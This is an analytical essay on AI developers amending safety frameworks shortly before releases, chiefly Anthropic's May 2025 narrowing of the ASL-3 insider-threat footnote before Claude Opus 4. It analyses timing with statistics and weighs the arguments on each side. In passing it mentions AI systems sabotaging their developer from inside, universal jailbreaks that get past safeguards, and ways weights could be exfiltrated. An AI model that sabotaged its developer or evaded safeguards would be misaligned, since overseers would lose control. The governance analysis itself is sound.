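# Safety policy amendments made shortly before a model release would trigger them

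## How a model triggers a safety policy, and how the policy is changed

A safety framework is a document that lists the dangerous capabilities an AI developer will test its models for and the safeguards it will put in place once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Meta has a Frontier AI Framework. The developer writes the rules, tests its own models against them, decides whether a rule applies, and can change the rules.

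Several developers have rewritten safety rules days or weeks before releasing a model that the old rules would have covered. In the clearest case, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. How much such a change matters depends on what the old rules required for the model and when those requirements would have taken effect.

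### The if-then rule

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 14, 2025 until February 2026, sets capability thresholds and the safeguards required when a model reaches them. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing safeguards are no longer good enough.

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level has a deployment standard, which guards against misuse by the model's users, and a security standard, which guards against theft of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it without the developer's protections. ASL-2 is the baseline, and its security standard should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 is meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, as well as attempted theft by attackers such as criminal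 groups and corporate spies, but not by a state that specifically targets Anthropic.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic must then have |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 deployment and security standards (expected, details to follow) |
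| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security standard, and a written case that the risks from models with misaligned goals are acceptably low |
| AI R&D-5 | Speed up AI progress so far that effective training compute grows about a thousandfold in a year, against roughly 35-fold in 2018–2024 | At least the ASL-4 security standard, and probably a written case as well |

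### From pretraining to release

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a mass of data. Anthropic planned to track "effective compute" during this stage, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computation. Once a model reaches four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, Anthropic classes it as "notably more capable" and must test it fully. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better prompting methods have the same effect, so a model already on sale may need testing again. A model below both thresholds needs no further tests unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, asks for them.

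In full testing, Anthropic must map the likely routes to catastrophic harm and run tests that provide strong evidence the model lacks the skills those routes require. It must also show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not elicit those skills, and make an informal forecast of how much the results might change before the next round of testing. Testers use versions of the model without the safety training that could hide a capability, because a real attacker might jailbreak or steal the model. Testing and the decision that follows should "ideally" end within about a month of the model becoming notably more capable.

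Staff then write a Capability Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer use to decide whether Anthropic has shown that the model is safely below the threshold. If Anthropic cannot show this, it must treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards, even if no one has found that the model is dangerous. If the two officers want to deploy the model, they first share this capability decision with the board of directors and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

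Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which this mattered. Its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to be released under ASL-2, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next most advanced model, whether or not it had found them necessary. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3, though it did rule out the need for ASL-4.

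Under version 2.2, ASL-3 is compulsory if the company cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's public announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, instead presents the step as a precaution that the policy permits, and dates the decision only to the lead-up to the release. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a company can prepare early by choice and later find that the preparations were required. But an outsider cannot work out from the announcement on which day the ASL-3 duties became binding on Opus 4, and so cannot measure how close to that day an amendment was made. The doubt about the model itself persisted. More than nine months after the announcement, Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the policy's later rewriting, wrote in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the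 risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial.

After the capability decision, staff write a second report arguing that the ASL-3 safeguards meet the standard, and the same two officers decide whether they do. If the officers approve and a follow-up assessment confirms that the model does not need ASL-4, Anthropic may release the model and train others above the threshold. The safeguards need new approval at least once a year.

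Most of these requirements apply before the release. Version 2.2 sets conditions under which Anthropic may "deploy or store" a model, because a thief can steal weights from a server even if no customer has used them. The security duty therefore applies once the company fails to show that the model is below the threshold. The deployment standard covers use by Anthropic's own staff as well as customers, although access controls and monitoring can replace the hardest red-teaming (simulated attacks on the safeguards) for internal use and for trusted testers. The rule also covers training of the next model, as described below. The main requirement added at release is to publish summaries of the two reports.

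OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability must have suitable security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability must also have safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. A change made a week before launch can therefore alter OpenAI's duties on misuse of a High model before they take effect, while a change to Anthropic's security standard in the same week may come after the duty to meet it has begun.

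### When the safeguards are not ready

If Anthropic decides that a model's capabilities require ASL-3 safeguards that do not yet exist, it must act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until they do. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that are quicker or simpler to build, provided they give the same level of assurance as the ASL-3 standard. For example, Anthropic could block some of the model's answers or send questions in a dangerous field to a weaker model. For security, it could keep the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else.

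If no interim measure is good enough, Anthropic must withdraw the model from use and replace it with one below the threshold until it can meet the deployment standard. If the gap is in security, Anthropic must delete the weights. It must also monitor its models in pretraining and pause any that are at least as capable as the model in question until the ASL-3 security standard is in place. Anthropic expected to need withdrawal or deletion only rarely, given the interim options. Still, a developer that misses the standard could lose a product or a training run, so it has a strong reason to look for another way to avoid that loss.

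### Changing the text

Anthropic can also clear a model for release by changing the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No other body in the procedure can refuse a change. Anthropic commits to updating the public text before any change takes effect and recording the differences in a change log. The two officers who propose changes also make the capability and safeguards decisions, and either of them can settle what an unintentionally ambiguous passage means.

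Version 2.2 sets no minimum notice, so publishing a change an hour before it takes effect would satisfy the clause. It also has no rule on which version governs a model whose training or testing began under an earlier one. Version 2.1 took effect on March 31, 2025, version 2.2 followed on May 14, and Opus 4 came out eight days later, so the policy almost certainly changed at least once during that model's development. Anthropic could judge such a model by the rules in force when training began, at the capability decision, or on release day without contradicting the document.

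An amendment made near a trigger may be one that the policy itself requires. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy requires the company, when it moves a model up to ASL-3, to add at the same time any further thresholds for which ASL-3 would be insufficient. Anthropic must also describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trains or deploys a model that reaches it.

Anthropic's policy changes have also become frequent. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions on its updates page from September 2023 to May 2026, and a ninth followed in July. Five of the nine date from 2026. The rule on giving notice of changes has become slightly weaker. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, the company may publish a new text on the day it takes effect. That version also has no rule for which version of the policy governs.

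Reaching a threshold also binds Anthropic less strictly than it used to. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the original policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, the fullest safeguards in the table of thresholds have been recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone, and its own plans are in a separate column.

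OpenAI's procedure is even shorter. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. This procedure also has no notice period.

### Why a developer would want to amend

Much of the motive for changing a safety policy is ordinary. Anthropic wrote its first thresholds before it had a model close to reaching them, and some of its guesses were poor. Its 2023 policy made a certain level of autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy and sustain itself) a trigger for the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. A year later the company concluded that this level did not require them, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. Anthropic also learned from its own lapses. In October 2024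 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ended, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The new policy extended the interval to six months because, the company said, the shorter one forced teams to put frequency ahead of quality. This relaxed a rule Anthropic had just broken, but since the overrun was only three days, the stated reason seems more likely than a wish to excuse the breach.

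Competition is another motive for changing a policy, and both companies allowed for it in theirs. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic said it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI has a similar clause, under which it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

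These motives grow stronger as a model nears a threshold. A rule that was easy to keep when the model was hypothetical can force a developer to miss a launch date once the model is finished, and perhaps to give up the next training run. The engineers who must build a control also learn at this stage what the policy's wording requires and whether anyone can do it in the time left. Good and bad reasons for amending the policy therefore tend to arise at the same time, and outsiders can rarely tell from a published change log which of them led to the change.

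Karnofsky, writing from inside Anthropic, says that if the company had declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, the old policy would have required it to pause or slow down unilaterally, with great damage to the company and little public benefit that he could see. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. He is defending a change he pushed for, which is a reason for some caution, but admitting to this pressure does not obviously help his case.

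If a policy treats failing to rule out a threshold as crossing it, the pressure on a developer grows, because weaker tests make the policy more likely to be triggered even when the model is no more dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but conceded that the threshold was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. A developer that struggles to rule out a threshold can build the safeguards, argue that the model is still below the threshold, or change the rule.

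Karnofsky thinks a developer who means to change the rule should do it early. He says Anthropic did not wait until the last possible moment because the old policy was distorting its work every day, and because a last-minute change would send a much worse signal to other companies. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, since he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year. He needed that time to persuade people and to get the policy drafted, although the amendment clause would have allowed the same change in a day.

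## What makes an amendment last-minute, and what its timing proves

Anthropic's change log lists the date each version of its policy took effect, but a date alone cannot show that a change was last-minute. If a developer releases a new model every month or two, almost any amendment to its policy will come shortly before a release.

An amendment is last-minute if it meets three conditions. It takes effect close to the trigger, the event that makes a requirement binding on a particular model. The people making it already know how that model performed in testing, or can make a good guess. And it changes the requirements the model must meet. A change that doesn't meet all three conditions may still be bad, but any objection to it has to be about its content.

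The developer's own testing schedule is a better guide to whether an amendment came close to a release than any fixed number of days, though fourteen days is a convenient cut-off for counting. Under version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic aimed to test a model and reach a decision in about a month, and an amendment made in that month takes effect while staff are still judging the model.

A company can know roughly whether a model will trigger its safety policy before the test report is finished. When Anthropic's leaders narrowed the security standard in May 2025, the company had already decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next most advanced model, so they had a good idea which model would have to meet the standard first.

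Anthropic called that change a "minor revision" to a footnote. But the footnote listed the attackers that the standard did not cover, so the revision reduced what the security around Claude Opus 4 had to withstand. Version 3.2, of April 2026, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It did not change the safeguards, so it would not have been a last-minute amendment even if Anthropic had published it the night before a launch.

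### Waivers, reinterpretations, corrections and tightenings

A developer can get a model past a rule without amending its policy by granting a waiver, which excuses that model and leaves the text unchanged. Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), allows something similar. Anthropic describes its safeguards in a Risk Report every three to six months. It promises either to keep to that description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in a later report, and to try hard to stop lasting changes from adding much risk. It can also revise its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, though it says it will try not to lower a goal just because it could not meet it. Anthropic can therefore relax a safeguard close to a release without issuing a new version of the policy, and anyone who only counts versions will miss the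 change.

A reinterpretation also leaves the policy's text unchanged. Anthropic disclosed one in October 2024. Its first policy had specified placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy, and its staff replaced them without amending the policy, although one reading of an ambiguous passage required an amendment. The company thought the new tasks were a better test, and they may have been, but it decided what its own rule meant and explained the choice afterwards.

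A correction changes a policy's wording but not what it requires. Developers can easily claim that a change is only a correction, and outsiders will struggle to check. On its updates page, Anthropic says that neither of the main changes in version 3.1 significantly altered the substance of the policy. It says much the same in the change log, but adds that the new wording of the AI research threshold involved "some substantive changes" to reflect the company's intent. One test is whether a model could meet the threshold on a fair reading of the old text but not under the new one. If so, the change is an amendment, at least for anyone who relied on that reading.

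Tightening a policy shortly before it would be triggered makes it harder for the developer to comply. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a post announcing higher safety and security standards for training the next generation of models. The company delayed pretraining from November to January to meet them. The change came very late, and Anthropic's leaders presumably had some idea of what the next model might be able to do. But a company does not delay training by six weeks to get a model past a rule. It might do so to look responsible while it asks for legislation, as Amodei did in the same post, but that would be a different motive and would need different evidence.

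Many amendments combine different kinds of changes. Version 3.4 made five changes, including revising the AI research threshold, reducing the number of staff who must receive the fully unredacted Risk Report, and requiring Anthropic to disclose its redactions. Anyone judging the timing of such a version has to consider each change separately.

People may also disagree about whether a change loosens or tightens a policy. Anthropic says version 3.3 revised CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, to "better track the threat model of concern". The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), described the same revision as a softening.

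### The dates that outsiders cannot see

Six dates matter in judging an amendment: when staff learn the model's results, when the developer makes its capability decision, when the board adopts the amendment, when the developer publishes it, when it takes effect, and when the model is released. Outsiders usually know the last three and have to guess the others.

Companies often announce an amendment on the day it takes effect, as Anthropic did with version 3.0 of its safety policy on February 24, 2026. The change log doesn't say when the board approved that version, and work on an amendment can start much earlier. Karnofsky worked on version 3.0 for a year. When a change takes effect just before a launch, the company may have settled it before anybody had tested the model, or somebody may have drafted it that week.

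Test results rarely have a single date, because staff see partial results before final ones. Even the end of training can stay private for months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its November 2026 findings, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, included rough training dates for three unreleased models. One finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8. At the time, nobody outside the company could have known whether a more capable model was about to finish training. Even now, the rough date of July doesn't show whether the first model finished before or after the policy took effect.

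System cards generally report the outcome of a capability decision but not its date. A rare exception came from the prospectus that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator for its planned sale of shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of it. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the AI research threshold, and on November 10 it said it had determined that the threshold was met. If the earlier text was up to date, Anthropic made the decision within those eight days. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

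Anthropic said it based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The decision was not about a release. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, dated one day before the filing, Anthropic says the model does not appear to have met the threshold, though the company is unsure.

The example also shows that whether an amendment counts as last-minute depends on which event is taken as the trigger. Version 3.4 had revised the same threshold on July 8, about four months before the decision. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. If they had, the amendment came at most a week before the crossing, and possibly after it. METR did not conclude that they had crossed it, and Zinner reports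 that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not.

The order of events matters as much as the time between them. A board that changes a requirement before anyone has tested the model is making rules as usual. If it acts between the first results and the capability decision, it can influence what the developer has to decide. If it acts after the decision, the old requirement may already apply, and the developer may have been violating it for some days, as may have happened in the ASL-3 case.

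### Eight amendments and what followed them

Capability decisions can rarely be dated, so most of the intervals below end at a model's release. The 2026 release dates come from *Claude Opus 4.8* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. OpenAI announced the second version of its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* on April 15, 2025, and released o3 and o4-mini the next day. For version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the table uses July 15, the date for which METR assessed the models.

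| Amendment | Took effect | Next release or other relevant date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic RSP 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | 52 days |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2 | April 15, 2025 | o3 and o4-mini, April 16, 2025 | 1 day |
| Anthropic RSP 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | 8 days |
| Anthropic RSP 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Anthropic model of April 16, 2026 | 51 days |
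| Anthropic RSP 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Anthropic model of April 16, 2026 | 14 days |
| Anthropic RSP 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, May 28, 2026 | 29 days |
| Anthropic RSP 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, May 28, 2026 | 2 days |
| Anthropic RSP 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Models in use on July 15, 2026 | 7 days |

When Zinner checked Anthropic's policy page in November 2026, the latest entry was still the August Risk Report.

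Measuring from an amendment to the release overstates how long before the trigger the amendment came, because the capability decision comes before the release. The amendment may have come after that decision. The interval could also be shorter if a limited preview counts as a release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was in use by April 2026, and counting from its first day of use could shorten the figures for versions 3.0 and 3.1.

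An amendment may also matter more for a later model than for the next release. Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold two days before launching Claude Opus 4.8, which scores modestly higher than the April model on Epoch AI's index of general capability (160 against 157). The change may have mattered more for a stronger model that Anthropic was still preparing, such as Mythos 5. The connection to the next release is much firmer for version 2.2, because Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied the standard it had just narrowed.

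### What chance alone would produce

How suspicious a short interval between an amendment and a release is depends on how often such intervals would occur by chance. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect in the 236 days from February 5 to September 28, 2026, counting both ends. Even if it had chosen the dates without considering its launches, some of them would have fallen in the 14 days before a release.

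The two releases that Epoch AI dates account for 28 of the 236 days (April 2–15 and May 14–27), or 12 percent. Versions 3.1 and 3.3 both fall on those days. This looks mildly suspicious, because chance would put only 0.6 of a version there on average, and the probability of two or more is about 11 percent.

But 12 percent is too low, because Anthropic released other models in the period and each one adds up to 14 days. On a rough count of all of them, about two fifths of the days fell within a fortnight before a release. That is some 94 days, or roughly what seven well-spaced releases would cover. Two fifths of five versions is two, exactly the number that landed there. The probability of at least two is

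1 − 0.6⁵ − (5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴) = 1 − 0.078 − 0.259 = 0.66

so chance alone would produce a record like Anthropic's, or a worse-looking one, about two times in three. The conclusion survives a small error in the count. If a release soon after version 3.4 raised the number to three, chance would still produce three or more about 32 percent of the time.

The choice of cut-off is a bigger weakness, because an accuser and a defender could each choose a reasonable window and report the result they wanted. Version 3.1 took effect exactly 14 days before the April release, so a 13-day window would include only version 3.3. A 30-day window would include at least three of the five versions.

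Five versions are also too few to rule out deliberate timing. If each version had a two-fifths chance of falling in the window, four or more of the five would do so about 9 percent of the time. Only five out of five, which has a 1 percent probability, would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A company could therefore time most of its amendments to suit its launches without this test detecting it. The calculation also assumes that the versions are independent, which they are not, since Anthropic wrote version 3.1 partly to clear up ambiguities in version 3.0. And it gives version 3.2, which strengthened outside oversight, the same weight as a change to a threshold.

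This does not fully apply to 2025. Anthropic released models less often then, and none came out in the 52 days between version 2.1 and Opus 4, so version 2.2 was less likely to fall eight days before a release by chance. But two amendments that spring are too few to show a pattern, so the case against version 2.2 has to rest mainly on what it changed.

### From timing to motive

The innocent explanation for a late amendment is that testing exposed a badly written rule, as it did in Anthropic's first year with its policy. The 2023 text called for a sixfold safety margin, so that a model would have to be scaled up much further before it became dangerous. The tests that staff ran in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish this margin, and the company concluded that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. Somebody drafting the rule in 2023 could easily have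 missed the problem. Anthropic has had similar trouble with its AI research threshold, which it revised in April 2026 and again in July. It said that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The suspicious explanation is that developers also learn during testing how much a rule will burden them. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report implied that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. When a result is this close, a small difference in wording can decide whether the threshold is met. It is not public whether anyone at Anthropic had done this calculation by July 8, when the revised wording took effect.

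Amendments made for convenience and amendments made in good faith can both be expected to come late, so timing does little to distinguish them. As an invented example, suppose that developers make 25 percent of amendments for convenience and the rest in good faith. In the last two weeks before release come 80 percent of the convenient amendments and 60 percent of the good-faith ones. By Bayes' rule, learning that an amendment was late then multiplies the odds that it was made for convenience by 80/60, from 1:3 to 4:9, which raises the probability from 25 to 31 percent.

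Now suppose all convenient amendments loosen a requirement and half of the honest ones do. Learning that this late amendment loosens a requirement doubles the odds that it is convenient to 8:9, a probability of 47 percent. In this example, the direction of the change is much better evidence than its date. The date would be equally strong evidence only if honest amendments were timed at random, with 40 percent of them landing in the last fortnight, and the innocent explanation gives good reason to think they aren't.

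The most useful further evidence would show whether the amendment changed the outcome. If the model would also have passed under the old text, the developer's motive for amending it hardly matters. A developer could show this by judging the model under both versions and publishing both results.

Dated drafts would also help. A draft written before the first test results would remove most of the suspicion, and one that first appeared a few days after a bad result would add to it. Karnofsky's account of version 3.0 is evidence of this kind, though it is an insider's recollection, not a set of documents.

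Outsiders can already check whether a company's stated reason for an amendment explains its date. Anthropic says that readers pointed out the ambiguities in version 3.0 after its release, which is enough to explain a revision five weeks later without reference to the April model. If a company could have given the same reason a year earlier, the reason doesn't explain the timing.

The direction of a developer's changes over several years is also evidence. If drafting errors are accidental, some rules should turn out to be too weak, and the developer should sometimes discover this at an inconvenient moment. If a developer only ever found its rules too strict, and only when a model was nearly ready, it would be hard to believe that the errors were accidental. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining counts in its favour on this point.

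Most of the decisive evidence is in the companies' own files, and METR's review suggests how an outsider might get access to it. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the Risk Report and other unpublished data, and kept the right to redact non-public information from the published review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A similar arrangement could give a reviewer the drafts of an amendment and the dates of the test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, where the company could respond to the reviewer's findings.

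But a critic of a late amendment does not have to prove a bad motive. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, even if she would decide it fairly, because nobody else can be sure that she did. People who rewrite a safety requirement after seeing the results it will apply to have a similar conflict of interest. They may be right to change the rule, but the public loses the chance to learn whether the company would have followed the old one when doing so was against its interests.

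## Lowering a safeguard: the ASL-3 security standard and Claude Opus 4

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic rewrote a footnote about insiders, people whose work already gives them some access to the company's systems. It released Claude Opus 4 eight days later. The next day Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, accused the company of weakening its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. He also suspected that Anthropic had been breaking its policy before the change. The published record makes the accusation plausible but does not establish a breach, and Greenblatt did not claim that it did.

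### Who moved out of scope

The ASL-3 security standard lists the attackers that Anthropic must be "highly protected" against, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". On May 14, Anthropic kept this list the same but changed the footnote to "internal employees", which specifies which employees the standard does not cover.

In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". This exclusion covered only employees who were both very capable and working for a foreign state or under its control. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised.

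The new footnote defines both kinds of insider by their access, regardless of skill. A basic insider does not have persistent or time-limited access to "systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access. An expert hacker in the finance department who cannot get access to those systems is therefore a basic insider. The definitions overlap, because somebody who could request access but has not done so fits both. Anthropic presumably means to count that person as sophisticated, since the words about requesting access would otherwise have no effect.

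| Who tries to steal the weights | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee without access to systems that process weights | In scope | In scope |
| Employee who has such access or can request it | In scope, as part of "most insider risk" | Out of scope |
| Employee without access who works for a foreign state | In scope unless highly sophisticated | Out of scope |
| Highly sophisticated employee under a state's control | Out of scope | Out of scope |
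| Criminals using a hacked employee's account | In scope | In scope |

The change mainly affects employees with access who might steal the weights for money, out of conviction or for a rival company. It made little difference for employees who work for a state, because the main text of both versions already excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, including through "insider compromise".

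The word "most" had always allowed Anthropic some leeway, and the old footnote did not commit it to stopping every dishonest employee. But employees with access to the model weights are the obvious insider threat, because those without it must first break into the right systems, much as an outside hacker would. It would be hard to argue that a company had dealt with most insider risk if it had excluded everyone who could reach the weights.

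Anthropic has not said how many people this is. Its change log refers to a relatively small number of employees who might be capable of theft. Greenblatt pointed out that the footnote does not define when a system "processes" weights. He guessed that the phrase covers anyone who can work with the weights other than through a locked-down interface, which could be a large share of the technical staff.

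The risk of an attempted theft grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting a theft each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is then 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1 percent, with 100 people and about 22 percent with 2,500.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic explained the change briefly in the change log, giving a separate reason for each threshold that requires ASL-3 security. At CBRN-3, the weapons threshold, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that reliably gets past its safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft, so a few employees who could steal the weights did not add much to the risk. At AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating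 an entry-level researcher's work, it said the danger generally did not depend on theft, because it came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company.

Greenblatt could see how the argument about weapons might justify the weaker standard at that threshold, and he did not think a period of lower security around Opus 4 was a big deal in itself. But he objected that thieves might want a model for reasons unrelated to weapons, especially as models become more valuable. A stolen copy could then spread widely, and it would become more dangerous as people found better ways to draw out its abilities.

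Theft also does longer-lasting damage than a jailbreak. Anthropic expected to strengthen its filters within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak, but it cannot add filters to a stolen copy of the weights. Theft could therefore be much rarer than jailbreaking and still account for a good part of the risk.

If jailbreaks make theft by employees unimportant, as the argument about weapons implies, they should also make theft by criminal gangs unimportant, but Anthropic kept gangs in scope. Its table of thresholds requires ASL-3 security at CBRN-3 because of the risk of theft by attackers other than states. To exclude only employees, Anthropic has to rely on the claim that few of them could or would steal the weights, and it published no figure to support this.

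Greenblatt's most practical objection was that criminals who want the weights will typically hack somebody who has access and then do whatever that person can do. He doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised cybercrime if it was not protected against the employees whose accounts the criminals would use. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* (2025), a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, makes the same argument and calls the exclusion dubious.

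This is a good objection, but a company can be better protected against a hacked employee than against a dishonest one. A hacker with a stolen password may not have the employee's physical security key, and may not know what to ask for or how to make a request sound routine. Anthropic also counted stolen credentials and infected laptops among the attacks it had to defend against, so hijacked accounts were in scope. It included the coercion of employees as well, which is hard to reconcile with the new footnote. If a gang threatens an engineer into copying the weights, the gang is in scope but the engineer is not, and Anthropic does not say whether the standard covers the theft.

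Greenblatt also noted that the change made it harder for staff to object to weak security. Security-minded employees can judge the company's defences by asking themselves how they would steal the weights. An engineer who found this easy had grounds under the old footnote to complain that Anthropic was not meeting its standard, but the new footnote might permit the same weakness.

The argument about AI research is weaker. Greenblatt replied that a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job could seriously speed up the work of whoever stole it, because it would be fast, cheap, and better than people at some narrow tasks. He guessed that a model just over the threshold would make AI research about 1.5 times faster. ASL-3 security would have to suffice until a model reached AI R&D-5, which he thought might not happen until research was about five times faster. A careless or hostile group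 could gain a great deal by stealing a model in that range. He would have preferred AI R&D-4 to trigger ASL-4 security. According to the AI Lab Watch post, a developer whose research models can be stolen immediately risks being overtaken if it gives safety much priority.

Anthropic's own table also lists the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft, as a requirement at AI R&D-4. That might be justified because some of the same controls could hinder a model that was trying to sabotage the company. But this would be a reason to keep insiders in scope, since an AI system that works inside Anthropic and can reach the machines that hold the weights is in much the same position as an employee with access.

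This dispute had little bearing on Opus 4. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the May 2025 release because of concerns about weapons, and nine months later it still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. For the Opus 4 release, Anthropic therefore needed only the argument about weapons, which is the better of the two.

### The security around Opus 4

Anthropic says in its activation report that it added more than 100 security controls. It measured its security against the list of attackers in version 2.2, which was then eight days old. That list includes basic insiders but excludes sophisticated and state-compromised ones.

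The control that affects insiders most directly requires an employee who needs the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Staff computers will run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code need extra review.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are kept. The weights are a very large file, so a thief needs either a fast connection or a lot of time. For example, if the file were one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabits per second (both figures are invented), copying it would take more than nine days, and somebody might notice in that time. In May 2025 the company called these limits preliminary and expected them eventually to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, which implies that they did not yet do so.

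The approval rule and the data limits hinder dishonest employees as well as hackers, so Anthropic still had some protection against the people its standard no longer covered, and its security may have been better than the standard now required. In October 2024 Anthropic had already published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included ending persistent, high-privilege access to the weights, granting temporary access only with a colleague's approval, and testing its defences with simulated insider attacks.

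But the people who can use the approval rule come close to being sophisticated insiders, because they can request time-limited access and the footnote excludes anyone who can do that. Moving staff from standing access to access on request makes the weights safer, but the standard still excludes those staff.

Parts of the report suggest that Anthropic only narrowly met the standard. The policy expected 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or related matters, and the company reported 5.2 percent. Outside auditors examined the first design of the controls and made what Anthropic calls "important suggestions", but the company does not say what they were or whether any concerned insiders. Anthropic still had to resolve and reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Its public announcement also promised continued improvements to its defences against "more sophisticated insider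 threats", the category it had removed from the standard the week before. Large organisations always have some exceptions to their security rules, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic had a reason to want a narrower standard.

### Was Anthropic in breach before May 14?

Greenblatt's suspicion rests on an inference about the days before the amendment. Set out in full, it needs five premises:

1. Anthropic owed ASL-3 security as soon as it could not show that Opus 4 was safely below CBRN-3.
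2. It could not show this.
3. It reached that conclusion before May 14.
4. Its security at the time satisfied the new footnote but not the old one.
5. It had no interim measures that made up the difference.

If all of these are true, Anthropic was violating its policy from the day of the capability decision until the day it changed the footnote.

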